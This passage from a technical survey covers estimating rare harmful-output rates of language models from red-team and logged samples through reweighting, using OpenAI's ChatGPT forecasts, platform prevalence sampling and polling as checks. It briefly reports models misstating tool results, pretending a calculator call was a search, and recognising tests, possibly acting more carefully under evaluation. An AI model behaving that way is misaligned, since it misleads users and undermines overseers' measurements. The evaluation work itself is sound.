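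The tests used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. To limit computation, most tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text instead of harmful instructions in general. Of the forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes and models, the share was 72%. Forecasts that assumed a log-normal distribution were less accurate and were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

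Jones and colleagues also forecast aggregate risk, the probability that at least one of $n$ prompts draws the harmful output. For random prompts with a harm rate of $\theta$, this probability is $1-(1-\theta)^n$. At a harm rate of 115 per 100,000, it is 68% for 1,000 prompts, so it is a poor measure of how often harm occurs once usage is large. Starting from 1,000 prompts, the forecasts of aggregate risk were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20. That may be precise enough to warn a developer that a rare failure will appear after release, but an error that large in the example's harm rate would not distinguish 6 per 100,000 from 2,300 per 100,000.

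Jones and colleagues assume that the evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Angell and colleagues make the same assumption, and tested their forecasts by randomly dividing 7,725 paraphrases into an evaluation set and a deployment set. Balancing weights could in principle relax this assumption by replacing the share of evaluation prompts above each danger level with a weighted share. But the line used for extrapolation depends on only ten prompts, and any error in their weights would carry over into the extrapolation.

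### Which text features to balance

All methods that estimate weights need a numerical description of the text. Guerdan and colleagues converted each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and compressed it to 15 dimensions. Additional dimensions correlated little with the ratings or with whether a conversation came from the sample or the target. Results were stable with 12 or more dimensions.

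Adding features can make the weights worse even when the features are accurate. Suppose 20 independent yes-or-no features have nothing to do with harm, and each appears in 70% of red-team prompts and 50% of production prompts. Weighting by the correct density ratios for one such feature multiplies the variance of the weighted average by 1.19. For all 20, the factor is about 33, so 1,000 weighted prompts give only about as much precision as 31 unweighted ones. An embedding can contain hundreds of such features, including formatting habits that identify red-team prompts almost perfectly. Overlap then nearly disappears, and the density ratios become close to zero or extremely large.

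*Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* (ICML 2026) gives a theoretical account of this failure. It studies intervals for a model judge's scores when the texts to be judged differ from those used to calibrate the judge. Density-ratio methods should restore the right coverage, but they can fail in high-dimensional text spaces because most of the information in a text is irrelevant to the judge's errors. The paper proposes RoWCI, which first reduces each text to a short structured description of whatever explains those errors, then computes weights from only that description. RoWCI's coverage was closer to the intended level than that of other calibration methods when the evaluated model, the way of generating responses or the topic changed. *Range-GRPO* (2026), which credits RoWCI to Noh and colleagues, uses it in training a language model, also to keep irrelevant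 variation from destabilising the weights.

The corresponding approach for a harm rate is to keep the features that predict harm and drop those that only predict selection. Dropping a feature unrelated to harm causes no bias, even if it is far more common in the red-team sample than in production, so separating the two samples isn't reason enough to keep an embedding dimension. The evaluator should choose the features using other judged outputs, such as those of an earlier model, so that chance harms in the current sample don't influence the weights.

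It is also useful to add to the list a harm probability predicted by a model trained on those earlier outputs. If the true harm probability is a linear function of this prediction, balancing the prediction and a constant removes the bias. But the prediction has to vary with wording as well as topic. If a classifier gives all 25 paraphrases of a request the same score, balancing that score does not correct for which paraphrase the red-teamer chose.

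## Field checks against known rates

A field check compares an estimated rate with one measured in the real population. The closest published example for language models is from OpenAI, which forecast how often new versions of ChatGPT would misbehave and compared the forecasts with the rates it measured after release. The forecasts used random prompts without weights, so they don't test weighting. Evidence on weighting comes from other fields. Social media companies use samples skewed towards suspicious items to estimate how often users see forbidden content, and pollsters weight volunteer samples and compare the results with official statistics.

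### Forecasts for new versions of ChatGPT

In OpenAI's July 2026 study, Williams and colleagues drew user messages uniformly from conversations with an earlier model, cut each conversation off after the chosen message, and had the new model write the next reply. A separate model, GPT-5 Thinking, judged the reply under fixed instructions for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same judge to real traffic from the new model. Because one judge produced both the forecast and the measured rate, the comparison can't reveal mistakes that the judge makes equally in both settings.

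About 700,000 of the 1.3 million conversations came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Across 60 forecasts, the logarithms of the predicted and measured rates had a correlation of 0.91. This partly reflects the fact that some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so forecasting no change from one version to the next would probably also produce a high correlation.

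### Scores on selected prompts

OpenAI also tests its models on Challenging Prompts, the production prompts that had already induced misbehaviour. The table compares GPT-5.1's scores on them with its measured rates in production, and the last column gives the ratio of the two.

| Category | Unsafe on Challenging Prompts | Unsafe in production, per 100,000 turns | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.6% | 53.0 | 125 |
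| Violent wrongdoing | 4.1% | 19.7 | 208 |
| Harassment | 29.4% | 70.4 | 418 |
| Hate | 15.9% | 38.0 | 418 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 16.3% | 23.6 | 691 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 8.7% | 9.4 | 926 |
| Violence | 14.5% | 11.3 | 1,283 |
| Self-harm | 7.2% | 5.5 | 1,309 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 2.0 | 0 |

No single scaling factor works for all of these categories. Dividing every score by 125 gives the right rate for sexual content, but it gives 127 per 100,000 for hate, more than three times the measured rate, and 58 per 100,000 for self-harm, more than ten times the measured rate. No factor can work for extremism, because the test found no unsafe outputs.

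A separate factor for each category doesn't work either, because the ratio changes between models. For hate, it was about 1,026 for GPT-5, 418 for GPT-5.1, 118 for GPT-5.2 and 146 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content on 5.7% of the selected prompts, about half of GPT-5's 11.7%, but its production rate was more than three times as high (39.0 against 11.4).

Suppose that, in the four-cell example, a new version differs only in being ten times as likely to answer ordinary prompts harmfully, with a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.0001. The true harm rate rises from 115 to 199 per 100,000, but the unweighted share of harmful outputs in the red-team sample rises only from 10,241 to 10,250 per 100,000, because only a tenth of its prompts are ordinary. Weights that balance all four kinds of prompt would give the right expected rate for both versions, but no formula that starts from the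 unweighted share could.

Williams and colleagues tried a more flexible conversion from scores to rates. For each category $c$, they fitted

$$\log q_c=\alpha_c\log x_c+\beta_c,$$

where $x_c$ is a model's unsafe share on Challenging Prompts and $q_c$ its rate in production. They fitted the two coefficients to three earlier models, then used GPT-5.4's score to predict its production rate. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, they added half a case to each count and one to each sample size.

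Three points are very few for fitting a line. For sexual content, the published rates imply a slope of about −0.96, so a worse score on the selected prompts predicts less sexual content in production. GPT-5.4 scored slightly worse than any earlier model, so the formula predicted a low rate of 53.9 per 100,000, when the measured rate was 110.2. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the selected prompts, and the formula predicted 0.7 when the measured rate was 11.4. The forecasts from random prompts were much closer, at 92.1 for sexual content and 12.0 for non-violent wrongdoing.

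Random prompts gave the better forecast in six of the nine categories for which Challenging Prompts exist. To compare the methods overall, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of cases, and the difference in average score had a p-value of 0.047. This is weaker evidence than the p-value suggests, because the forecasts changed after the test was registered. The forecasts made before release gave a p-value of 0.13. After release, but before looking at the outcomes, they improved the simulation and got 0.006. They then found an error in the selected-prompt estimates and corrected it after seeing the outcomes, which made those estimates more accurate and raised the p-value to 0.047. Because of this late correction, they don't treat the result as confirmatory.

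This comparison did not use covariate weights on the selected prompts. The conversion formula uses only the total score, not which prompts drew unsafe answers, so its failures are not evidence against covariate weighting. But weighting would have had its own problem here, because selection into Challenging Prompts isn't ignorable.

### The previous model's rate as a forecast

A developer that has measured the last model's harm rate can predict that the next model will have the same rate. For GPT-5.4, forecasts from random prompts were better than this prediction in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse, and the registered test found no advantage (p = 0.66).

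The average depends heavily on the common categories. The rate of lying about tools, where the model misstates or invents what a tool returned, rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 turns, close to the simulation's prediction of 198. The rate of fabricated facts rose from 268 to 322, but the simulation had predicted a drop to 127. Excluding only fabricated facts would reverse the overall comparison.

The simulation did better in categories whose rates changed more. Its forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. A developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change, so the forecast is still useful as a warning. Across all the releases, when the rate of disallowed content changed by at least this factor, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13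 cases, and Challenging Prompts in seven.

A weighted estimate from red-team prompts should also be compared with the developer's last measurement. If that measurement was within a factor of 1.3 of the true rate, an estimate within a factor of two has little value to the developer, though it may look impressive for such a skewed sample.

### Errors from prompts and errors from the environment

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The measured rate was 35.2 per 100,000 turns, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been much closer.

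Williams and colleagues traced such errors to their sources by also testing GPT-5.4 on prompts from its own production traffic. The difference between its behavior in that test and in production comes from the test environment, since the model and the source of the prompts are the same. The difference between that test and the one using prompts from GPT-5.2's users comes from the change in prompts. The largest errors came mainly from the test environment. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

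Covariate weights can correct only the error that comes from the prompts, so even perfect weights would have left most of the error for calculator hacking. However, the two sets of prompts came from users of the same product a few months apart, and a red-team sample differs from production much more than that. A factor of 2.5 is therefore weak evidence of how large the prompt error would be for a red-team sample.

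Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the environment error arose because they generated the test answers with different software from the one that serves users, a mismatch they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem because their output may depend on files or websites that have changed. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, they had a language model imitate the tools. Another model, asked to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones, at first picked the simulated session as real in 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

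A model can also recognise from a prompt that it is being tested. When GPT-5.2 classified full transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of production transcripts. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, a hand-written prompt will produce less harm than a real user's prompt on the same topic. Weighting on topic, language and length would not correct this error. Prompts taken from real traffic avoid most of the problem, and OpenAI has started using the simulation alongside red-teaming in its safety reviews before release.

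### WildChat as a substitute for private traffic

Outside evaluators rarely have recent production prompts, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrote the last reply in 100,000 randomly chosen conversations. The forecasts missed the measured rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate in a category 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

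These errors are not corrected for the differences between WildChat and current traffic, since the study describes no reweighting. This makes WildChat an obvious place to test balancing weights. OpenAI could publish the averages of a few covariates in its recent traffic, and an outsider could weight WildChat to match them. If the weights worked perfectly, WildChat would represent recent traffic, and the average error should fall from 2.44 to about 1.75. The remaining error would come from the test environment, later changes in usage, and chance, which is considerable for the rarest categories. A smaller fall would show how much the published covariates miss.

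Outsiders also lack access to the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's judge uses along with the answer for some categories, such as fabricated facts. Weighting the prompts can't make up for this missing information. When the judge didn't have the reasoning, the average error of the WildChat forecasts in these categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant.

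Random prompts can also miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample conversations likely to go wrong and then correct for the bias, as researchers already do when estimating very rare outputs. They haven't tested this on production traffic, but social media companies have used the same approach for years.

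### Classifier-guided sampling on social media

Platforms use the term "prevalence" for the rate they want to know. Facebook (2019) defines it as the share of all content views that go to content violating its rules, and compares measuring it to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Each violating post therefore counts in proportion to its views, and one that nobody sees adds nothing.

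Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, explains how YouTube measures it. Getting the relative error down to 20% takes roughly 100 violating videos, and for rare kinds of violation a uniform sample often contains none. At the four-cell example's harm rate of 115 per 100,000, an evaluator would have to judge about 87,000 random prompts to find 100 harmful outputs. YouTube instead uses a classifier, a program that scores every video by how suspicious it looks. If $p(v)$ is a video's share of views and $g(s)$ the fraction of videos with score $s$ that break the rules, the best probability of drawing video $v$ is

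$$q(v)\propto p(v)\sqrt{g(S(v))}.$$

This is the same square-root rule that minimised variance in active testing. Each sampled video gets a weight of $p(v)/q(v)$, so a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

A classifier can greatly reduce precision if it gives very low scores to videos that break the rules. Liu warns that uploaders may learn to evade it, and that past samples may contain no violations at low scores, which would lead the program to stop sampling there. One protection is to draw a fraction $\lambda$ of the sample, between 0.1 and 0.5, in proportion to views alone, so that no weight exceeds $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.1$ and 1,000 judgments, one unexpected violation adds at most 1,000 per 100,000 to the estimate. This limit is still far too large for a harm rate near 100 per 100,000.

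Unfinished reviews can bias an estimate even when the sampling probabilities are known. Suppose half the sampled videos have high scores and half have low scores, and reviewers finish all the high-score videos but only half of the others. Dividing the weighted total by the number of finished reviews then overstates the contribution of high-score videos by a third and understates that of low-score videos by a third. Liu recommends calculating a rate within each range of scores and combining the rates by their shares of views, which removes this bias if unfinished reviews are random within each range. If violations take longer to confirm, the estimate will still be too low, and the only remedy is to wait for the remaining reviews.

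With this method, YouTube more than tripled the number of violating videos in its samples and narrowed its confidence intervals by over 30%. A uniform sample large enough to triple the number of violations would have narrowed the intervals by about 42%, so the gain in precision was slightly smaller than the increase in violations implies.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a similar system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The probability of drawing item $j$ is proportional to

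$$C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma}+\epsilon),$$

where $C_j$ is its number of views that day and $s_j$ its risk score. The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly the sample favours popular and risky items, and the small constant $\epsilon$ gives low-scoring items some additional chance. A language model then labels the sampled items, and the estimate weights each one by its views divided by its sampling probability.

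In three policy areas, the share of violations was 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as high in samples that used the risk score as in samples that used views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest could typically detect relative changes of 5% to 6.5% in violation rates. The company keeps the rates themselves confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with any other measurement. Dobi and colleagues can still check their estimates internally without knowing the true rates. When they update the risk classifier, they estimate the rates with both the old and new scores, and the results should agree apart from chance. A disagreement would reveal an error in the recorded probabilities, but the check can't detect labeling errors that affect both estimates.

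Label errors can be larger than sampling errors. Dobi and colleagues say that in many policy areas daily fluctuations come more from labelling decisions and changes in topic than from sampling. If the labeller detects a fraction $r$ of true violations and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of acceptable items, the corrected rate is

$$\theta=\frac{\theta_L-f}{r-f},$$

where $\theta_L$ is the rate from its labels. With a true rate of 115 per 100,000, a judge that detects 90% of harms and wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless outputs gives about 203. Weighting can't correct this. Pinterest normally monitors the two error rates and leaves the main estimate uncorrected.

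Labelling every product experiment separately would cost too much, according to *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026). Dobi and colleagues instead use a labelled probability sample to learn how risk scores translate into violation rates, then apply that conversion to all the views in an experiment. This resembles OpenAI's conversion from test scores to production rates, but it works on individual items and learns from a sample that represents real traffic, whereas OpenAI's method fits a line to three models' totals.

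### Intervals when violations are rare

The platforms also had the problem with normal confidence intervals seen in the four-cell example. In Liu's simulations of a problem like YouTube's, these intervals performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000 videos. In a simpler example with 1,000 videos, the estimated standard error was on average 40% too small when the low-risk group contained no violations. Oversampling risky videos makes this worse because it leaves fewer low-risk ones in the sample. A method that adds imaginary cases to each group, based on the width of the overall interval, worked better for YouTube.

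Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, dealt with even rarer violations at Facebook, sometimes as few as one in 100,000 items. Reviewers could label only about 1,000 items a day for each policy. For these policies the company reports an upper bound, which the true rate should exceed only 2.5% of the time. The simpler of their two methods divides the items into $K$ groups by classifier score. If group $k$ has $n_k$ labelled items, of which $n_k^+$ are violations, its estimated rate is

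$$\hat p_k=\frac{n_k^++1/K}{n_k+2/K},$$

and the overall estimate weights each group by its share of all items.

The test used simulated labels for real classifier scores, so the true rate was known. At a rate of 30 per 100,000, the upper bounds became reliable at about 20,000 labels. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the labelled data, gave upper bounds that were too low more often than intended, especially in small samples. With 30,000 labels, the average interval was still about 40 per 100,000 wide, which is more than the rate. Another policy had a higher rate, 260 per 100,000, but the method needed 50,000 labels because the violation rate varied more between scores. Bootstrapping needed at least 100,000 labels for that policy.

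With a typical red-team sample, this method would overestimate the harm rate. In the four-cell example, the 100 ordinary prompts usually draw no harmful output. When that happens, the formula for four groups gives ordinary prompts an estimated harm probability of about 0.25%, which adds 232 per 100,000 to the harm rate, while their true contribution is 9. This estimate is safer than zero, but it comes almost entirely from the imaginary cases and reflects very little of the model's behavior. Torabi and colleagues also found that their methods tended to overestimate prevalence when labels were scarce, which they prefer to underestimating it.

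All these platforms know the probability with which they sampled each item. Their experience supports recording those probabilities when a developer selects logged conversations for review, but it can't justify weights for a hand-written red-team set, which has no sampling probabilities.

### Weighted surveys against official figures

Pollsters face the harder version of the problem, because nobody knows the probability that a person will join an online panel. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018), a Pew Research Center study, tested how well weighting corrects for this. It compared answers from over 30,000 interviews in three commercial panels with 24 figures from high-quality government and academic surveys, on subjects such as voting, volunteering, smoking and health insurance.

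The study compared three basic methods. Raking adjusts the weights to match the population on one variable, then the next, and repeats the cycle until all the weighted shares match. Starting from equal weights, it produces the Kullback–Leibler balancing weights for those shares. Propensity weighting used a random forest, a machine-learning method that finds combinations of variables automatically, and weighted each person by the fitted odds. Matching paired each of 1,500 people in a representative sample with the most similar panel member and discarded the other panel members. The study ran each method with demographics alone (age, sex, education, race and region) and with demographics plus party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity.

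The table gives the average absolute bias in percentage points. Where there is a range, the bias depended on the sample size, which varied from 2,000 to 8,000.

| Method | Demographics | Demographics and political variables |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Raking | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| Propensity weighting | 7.7 | 6.4–6.7 |
| Matching | 7.5–7.9 | 6.0–7.3 |

The best result removed only about 30% of the bias. The choice of variables mattered much more than the choice of method. Adding the political variables lowered the average bias by 1.4 points. No method, alone or combined with others, beat raking by more than 0.3 points, and propensity weighting never beat it.

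The political variables helped most with questions closely related to them. On political engagement, such as voting, the unweighted bias averaged 22.3 points. Demographic weights reduced it to 19.4, and adding the political variables reduced it to 10.6. On personal finances, the political variables made the estimates slightly worse. One set of prompt weights is therefore likely to work well for some kinds of harm and badly for others. For example, a feature that marks requests for medical advice may greatly improve the estimate of dangerous medical answers without improving the estimate of hateful ones.

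Larger samples didn't help much. With raking on both sets of variables, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews cut the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the bias stayed at 6.3 points.

Google (2019) compared its own online surveys with the same kind of benchmarks. Its overall errors were similar to Pew's, but weighting reduced them by only 10%, compared with 24% for Pew. The benefit of weighting evidently depends on the sample and the available variables, so an evaluator can't assume that the 30% reduction in Pew's best case will hold elsewhere.

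*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) compared two large weighted surveys with official vaccination counts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A survey of Facebook users by the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University had about 250,000 responses a week, and the US Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey had about 75,000. By May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points, and Household Pulse by 14.

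If the Facebook survey's 250,000 respondents had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been about 0.2 points, but the actual error was about 85 times as large. Household Pulse weighted on education and race, which the Facebook survey did not, and was still off by 14 points, so the lack of weighting on those two variables can't fully explain the Facebook survey's error. A much smaller survey by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses a week, was more accurate because its panel was more representative to begin with. Bradley and colleagues connect the result to Meng's "big data paradox", in which a larger sample makes selection bias more damaging by shrinking the confidence interval around the wrong value.

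### From survey respondents to prompts

In the Pew study, random forests could find combinations of variables that simple raking would miss, but this barely improved the estimates. The remaining bias came from unmeasured characteristics. As in that study, variables probably matter most for red-team prompts, but the four-cell example suggests that the important variable may be a combination.

When harm is rare, the share of bias that weights remove is a poor guide to the estimate's accuracy. In the four-cell example, Kullback–Leibler weights on the two separate features remove over 99% of the unweighted sample's error, far more than any method achieved in the Pew study, but the estimate is still 46% too low. An average bias of six percentage points also has no direct equivalent for harm rates, most of which are far below one percent. Evaluators therefore need to know the error relative to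 the true rate.

Weighting can fail in both surveys and red-teaming when selection depends on the outcome itself. *balance* (Sarig, Galili and Eilat, 2023), a guide to Meta's survey-weighting software, gives the example of the 1936 *Literary Digest* poll. The magazine polled 10 million people, received about 2.4 million replies and predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the US presidential election, which he won easily. Its mailing list favoured richer voters, but research suggests that the larger problem was a greater willingness to reply among people who strongly disliked Roosevelt. Weighting by income could not have corrected for that. Red-teamers choose prompts because they expect them to produce harmful responses, so this problem is likely to be more severe in red-team samples than in most surveys.

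Evaluators of language models can read the whole prompt, while a pollster knows only what respondents choose to report. Evaluators can also run the model on any prompt they have permission to use, including a random sample from production, but a pollster can't make a random sample of people answer. A developer can therefore measure some harm rates directly and use them to check its weights. At GPT-5.4's rate of 322 fabricated facts per 100,000 turns, about 31,000 random turns would contain the 100 cases that Liu recommends. Unsafe answers about self-harm occur at a rate of 3.7 per 100,000, so the developer would need about 2.7 million turns to find as many.

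## Testing a reweighted rate and bounding its error

Evaluators who report a weighted rate for a rare harm usually have no direct measurement to compare it with. They can still look for signs that the weights have failed, and calculate how wrong the rate would be if the weights had failed in a way the data can't show.

### What the covariates can show

A simple check uses a covariate that the evaluator left out of the fit. If the weights are good, the covariate's weighted average in the selected sample should be close to its average in production. In the four-cell example, the Kullback–Leibler weights that balance dangerous subjects and role-play separately put 0.12% of the weight on prompts with both features, but these prompts make up 0.4% of production. A target sample of 10,000 prompts would contain about 40 of them, compared with the 12 implied by the weights, and a gap that large is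 very unlikely to be due to chance. With 1,000 target prompts, the expected counts are 4 and 1.2, and the evaluator would probably miss the problem.

Researchers commonly divide such a gap by the covariate's standard deviation and accept anything below 0.1. Here the result is 0.04. It would be only 0.06 even if the weights removed these prompts entirely, so this rule cannot detect that they are underrepresented. For rare features, the ratio of the two shares is more useful, and here it is 3.3.

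Very large weights are a sign of poor overlap. The effective sample size is 11% of the original sample in the four-cell example, compared with 80% in an example from *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025). Since effective sample size is a poor guide to precision when harm is rare, the evaluator should also report the most heavily weighted prompts' share of the total weight and how many of those prompts drew harmful output.

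Some production prompts may have no counterpart in the selected sample. The evaluator can estimate their share by matching each target prompt to its nearest selected prompt and counting the target prompts whose nearest match is too different. Suppose this share is 2%, and the weighted rate for the rest of the traffic is 100 per 100,000. Without any judged outputs from the missing 2%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 98 to 2,098 per 100,000. If the evaluator judged outputs for 3,000 random prompts from that 2% and found no harm, the upper limit would fall to about 100 per 100,000, ignoring uncertainty in the weighted rate.

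These checks can reveal a poor fit or poor overlap, but they cannot prove that selection is ignorable. Hartman and Huang (2022) note in *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* that some implications of ignorability can still be checked. For example, if selection is ignorable in two samples, such as red-team prompts and flagged logs, prompts with the same covariates should have the same harm probability in both. Suppose role-play prompts about weapons cause harm in 20% of 500 red-team attempts but only 8% of 200 logged ones. The difference is more than four standard errors, so selection is not ignorable in at least one of the samples. Agreement would be much weaker evidence, because both samples might over-represent the same vulnerable wordings.

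### A bound on the error from wrong weights

Suppose the correct weight for each prompt is the fitted weight multiplied by an unknown factor between $1/G$ and $G$. Let $p$ be the weighted harm rate, so harmful outputs have a share $p$ of the total weight and harmless ones have $1-p$. The rate is highest if every harmful output should have had $G$ times its weight and every harmless one $1/G$ times:

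$$p_{\max}=\frac{Gp}{Gp+(1-p)/G}=\frac{G^2p}{G^2p+1-p}.$$

Swapping the two factors gives the lower limit, $p/(p+G^2(1-p))$. When $p$ is small, the denominator of the upper limit is close to 1, so the rate can rise to almost $G^2$ times $p$. The table shows the limits for a weighted rate of 100 per 100,000. In the last two columns, the corrected weights must also have the same total as the fitted ones.

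| $G$ | Lower limit | Upper limit | Lower limit, total fixed | Upper limit, total fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 399 | 50 | 200 |
| 5 | 4 | 2,441 | 20 | 500 |

Aronow and Lee used the same idea for samples with unknown selection probabilities. Their method, as described in *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean under unknown probabilities* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017), limits the largest weight to $\gamma$ times the smallest, so $\gamma$ is $G^2$ when the starting weights are equal. Miratrix and colleagues applied it to the test scores of 847 Aymara students in Chile, whose observed average was 502. With $\gamma=9$, the average for all Aymara students could be between 410 and 591, less than a fifth below or above the observed average. With the same $\gamma$, a harm rate observed at 100 per 100,000 could be as high as 893. Miratrix and colleagues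 narrow their interval by assuming that the scores have a symmetric distribution or another regular shape, but they note that such assumptions are less often available for yes-or-no outcomes.

*Interpretable Sensitivity Analysis for Balancing Weights* (Soriano, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2021) instead limits the error in the odds of selection to a factor of $\Lambda$, an approach known as the marginal sensitivity model. If each retained chat's weight is the number of production chats it represents, the weight minus 1 can be off by up to a factor of $\Lambda$ in either direction. With $\Lambda=2$, a chat with a weight of 100 could have a true weight from 50.5 to 199. A chat that the company was certain to keep has a weight of 1, with no error allowed. For large weights, $\Lambda$ and $G$ mean nearly the same thing.

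Soriano and colleagues also report the smallest $\Lambda$ that would overturn a study's conclusion. It was about 5.5 for the effect of eating fish on mercury in the blood, but only 1.01 for the estimated effect of a job-training programme on earnings, so very slight errors in the weights would overturn that conclusion. An evaluator can do the same calculation for a safety threshold. If the weighted rate is 100 per 100,000 and a rate of 300 would be unacceptable, the conclusion that the rate is acceptable holds as long as $G$ is below 1.73.

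To include sampling error, Soriano and colleagues resample the data many times, refit the weights each time and take percentiles of the resulting limits. This doesn't work when no ordinary prompt has produced harmful output, because no resample will contain an ordinary prompt that did. The formula also fails, since $p=0$ gives an upper limit of zero for any $G$. The evaluator should then put a valid upper confidence limit into the formula instead of $p$.

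### Using balance to narrow the bound

The $G^2$ bound is often too pessimistic because it cuts the weight of every harmless output. With $G=2$ and a rare harm, the total weight falls by almost half, even though the true density ratios average 1 over the selected sample, apart from chance. *Covariate Balancing Sensitivity Analysis for Extrapolating Randomized Trials across Locations* (Nie, Imbens and Wager, 2021) therefore requires the corrected weights to satisfy the same balance equations as the fitted ones. Balancing just the constant fixes the total weight, which lowers the limit on a rare rate from about $G^2p$ to about $Gp$.

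Balancing more functions narrows the bound further. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (Dorn and Guo, 2021) shows that bounds are almost always too wide if they ignore the covariate distribution. It derives the narrowest possible bounds under the marginal sensitivity model, but its guarantees for estimates from a sample assume a continuous outcome. With a few kinds of prompt and yes-or-no labels, the bound is easy to calculate. The corrected weights must keep their total within each kind, so a harm probability of $m$ can rise only to the smaller of $Gm$ and $1-(1-m)/G$. In the four-cell example, with weights that balance all four kinds and $G=5$, the upper limit is 2,787 per 100,000 if the corrected weights have no balance constraint, 573 if they must keep their overall total, and 509 if they must keep their total within every kind.

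If the production averages come from a small target sample, requiring exact balance can exclude the true weights. *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* (2019) loosens the constraints enough that the true weights satisfy them with high probability.

### Choosing a plausible G

The evaluator can't determine $G$ from the data but can measure how much the weights change when a known covariate is left out. Omitting the combination of dangerous subject and role-play from the four-cell fit changes the weight on those prompts by a factor of 3.3 and every other weight by a factor of less than 1.2. With $G=3.3$, the estimate of 62 has an upper limit of 206 if the total weight is fixed and 676 if it isn't. Both limits are above the true rate of 115.

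Unmeasured differences can be larger than measured ones, especially after an adaptive search. In the earlier example of a program that repeated successful wordings, vulnerable wordings were 3.8 times as common in the sample as in production, even though every prompt had the same covariates. An evaluator who suspects such a search should use a $G$ of at least 3.8.

Hartman and Huang limit the average size of the errors instead of the largest one. Let $\varepsilon$ be the fitted weights minus the ideal weights, $\rho$ the correlation between $\varepsilon$ and the outcome, and $R^2$ the variance of $\varepsilon$ divided by the variance of the ideal weights. Then

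$$\text{bias}=\rho\sqrt{\operatorname{var}(Y)\,\operatorname{var}(w)\,\frac{R^2}{1-R^2}}.$$

An evaluator who uses this method for rare harms has to consider much smaller values of $R^2$ than a pollster would. In the four-cell example, leaving out the combination gives an $R^2$ of about 0.00002 and a correlation of about −0.13, but almost halves the estimated harm rate. *Design Sensitivity and Its Implications for Weighted Observational Studies* (2023) compares a model of this type with the marginal sensitivity model and warns that the limits from both may be wider than necessary.

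The evaluator may also observe a feature in the selected sample without knowing its share of production. Suppose red-team prompts written in code have a harm probability of 10%, and other prompts, after weighting, have a harm probability of 0.05%. The harm rate is about 60 per 100,000 if coded prompts make up 0.1% of production, and about 150 per 100,000 if they make up 1%. Reporting both figures is more informative than choosing a value of $G$ for this feature.

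### Why a larger log doesn't remove selection bias

Retained logs can contain millions of conversations, which makes it tempting to ignore how the company selected them. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of an unweighted average:

$$\bar Y_n-\bar Y_N=\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sigma.$$

Here $\bar Y_n$ is the average outcome in the log, $\bar Y_N$ is the average over all $N$ production turns, and $f=n/N$ is the share of turns that the log contains. The standard deviation of the outcome over all turns is $\sigma$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between being in the log and being harmful. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the company chose the log. With random sampling, $\rho$ is typically about $1/\sqrt N$ and the error shrinks as the sample grows, but with other kinds of selection $\rho$ need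 not shrink as $N$ grows.

Suppose the true harm rate is 100 per 100,000 turns, and a company logs 15% of harmful turns and 10% of harmless ones. The harm rate in the log is then about 150 per 100,000, however much traffic there is. The correlation between a turn being harmful and being logged is only 0.0053, which would look negligible in most research.

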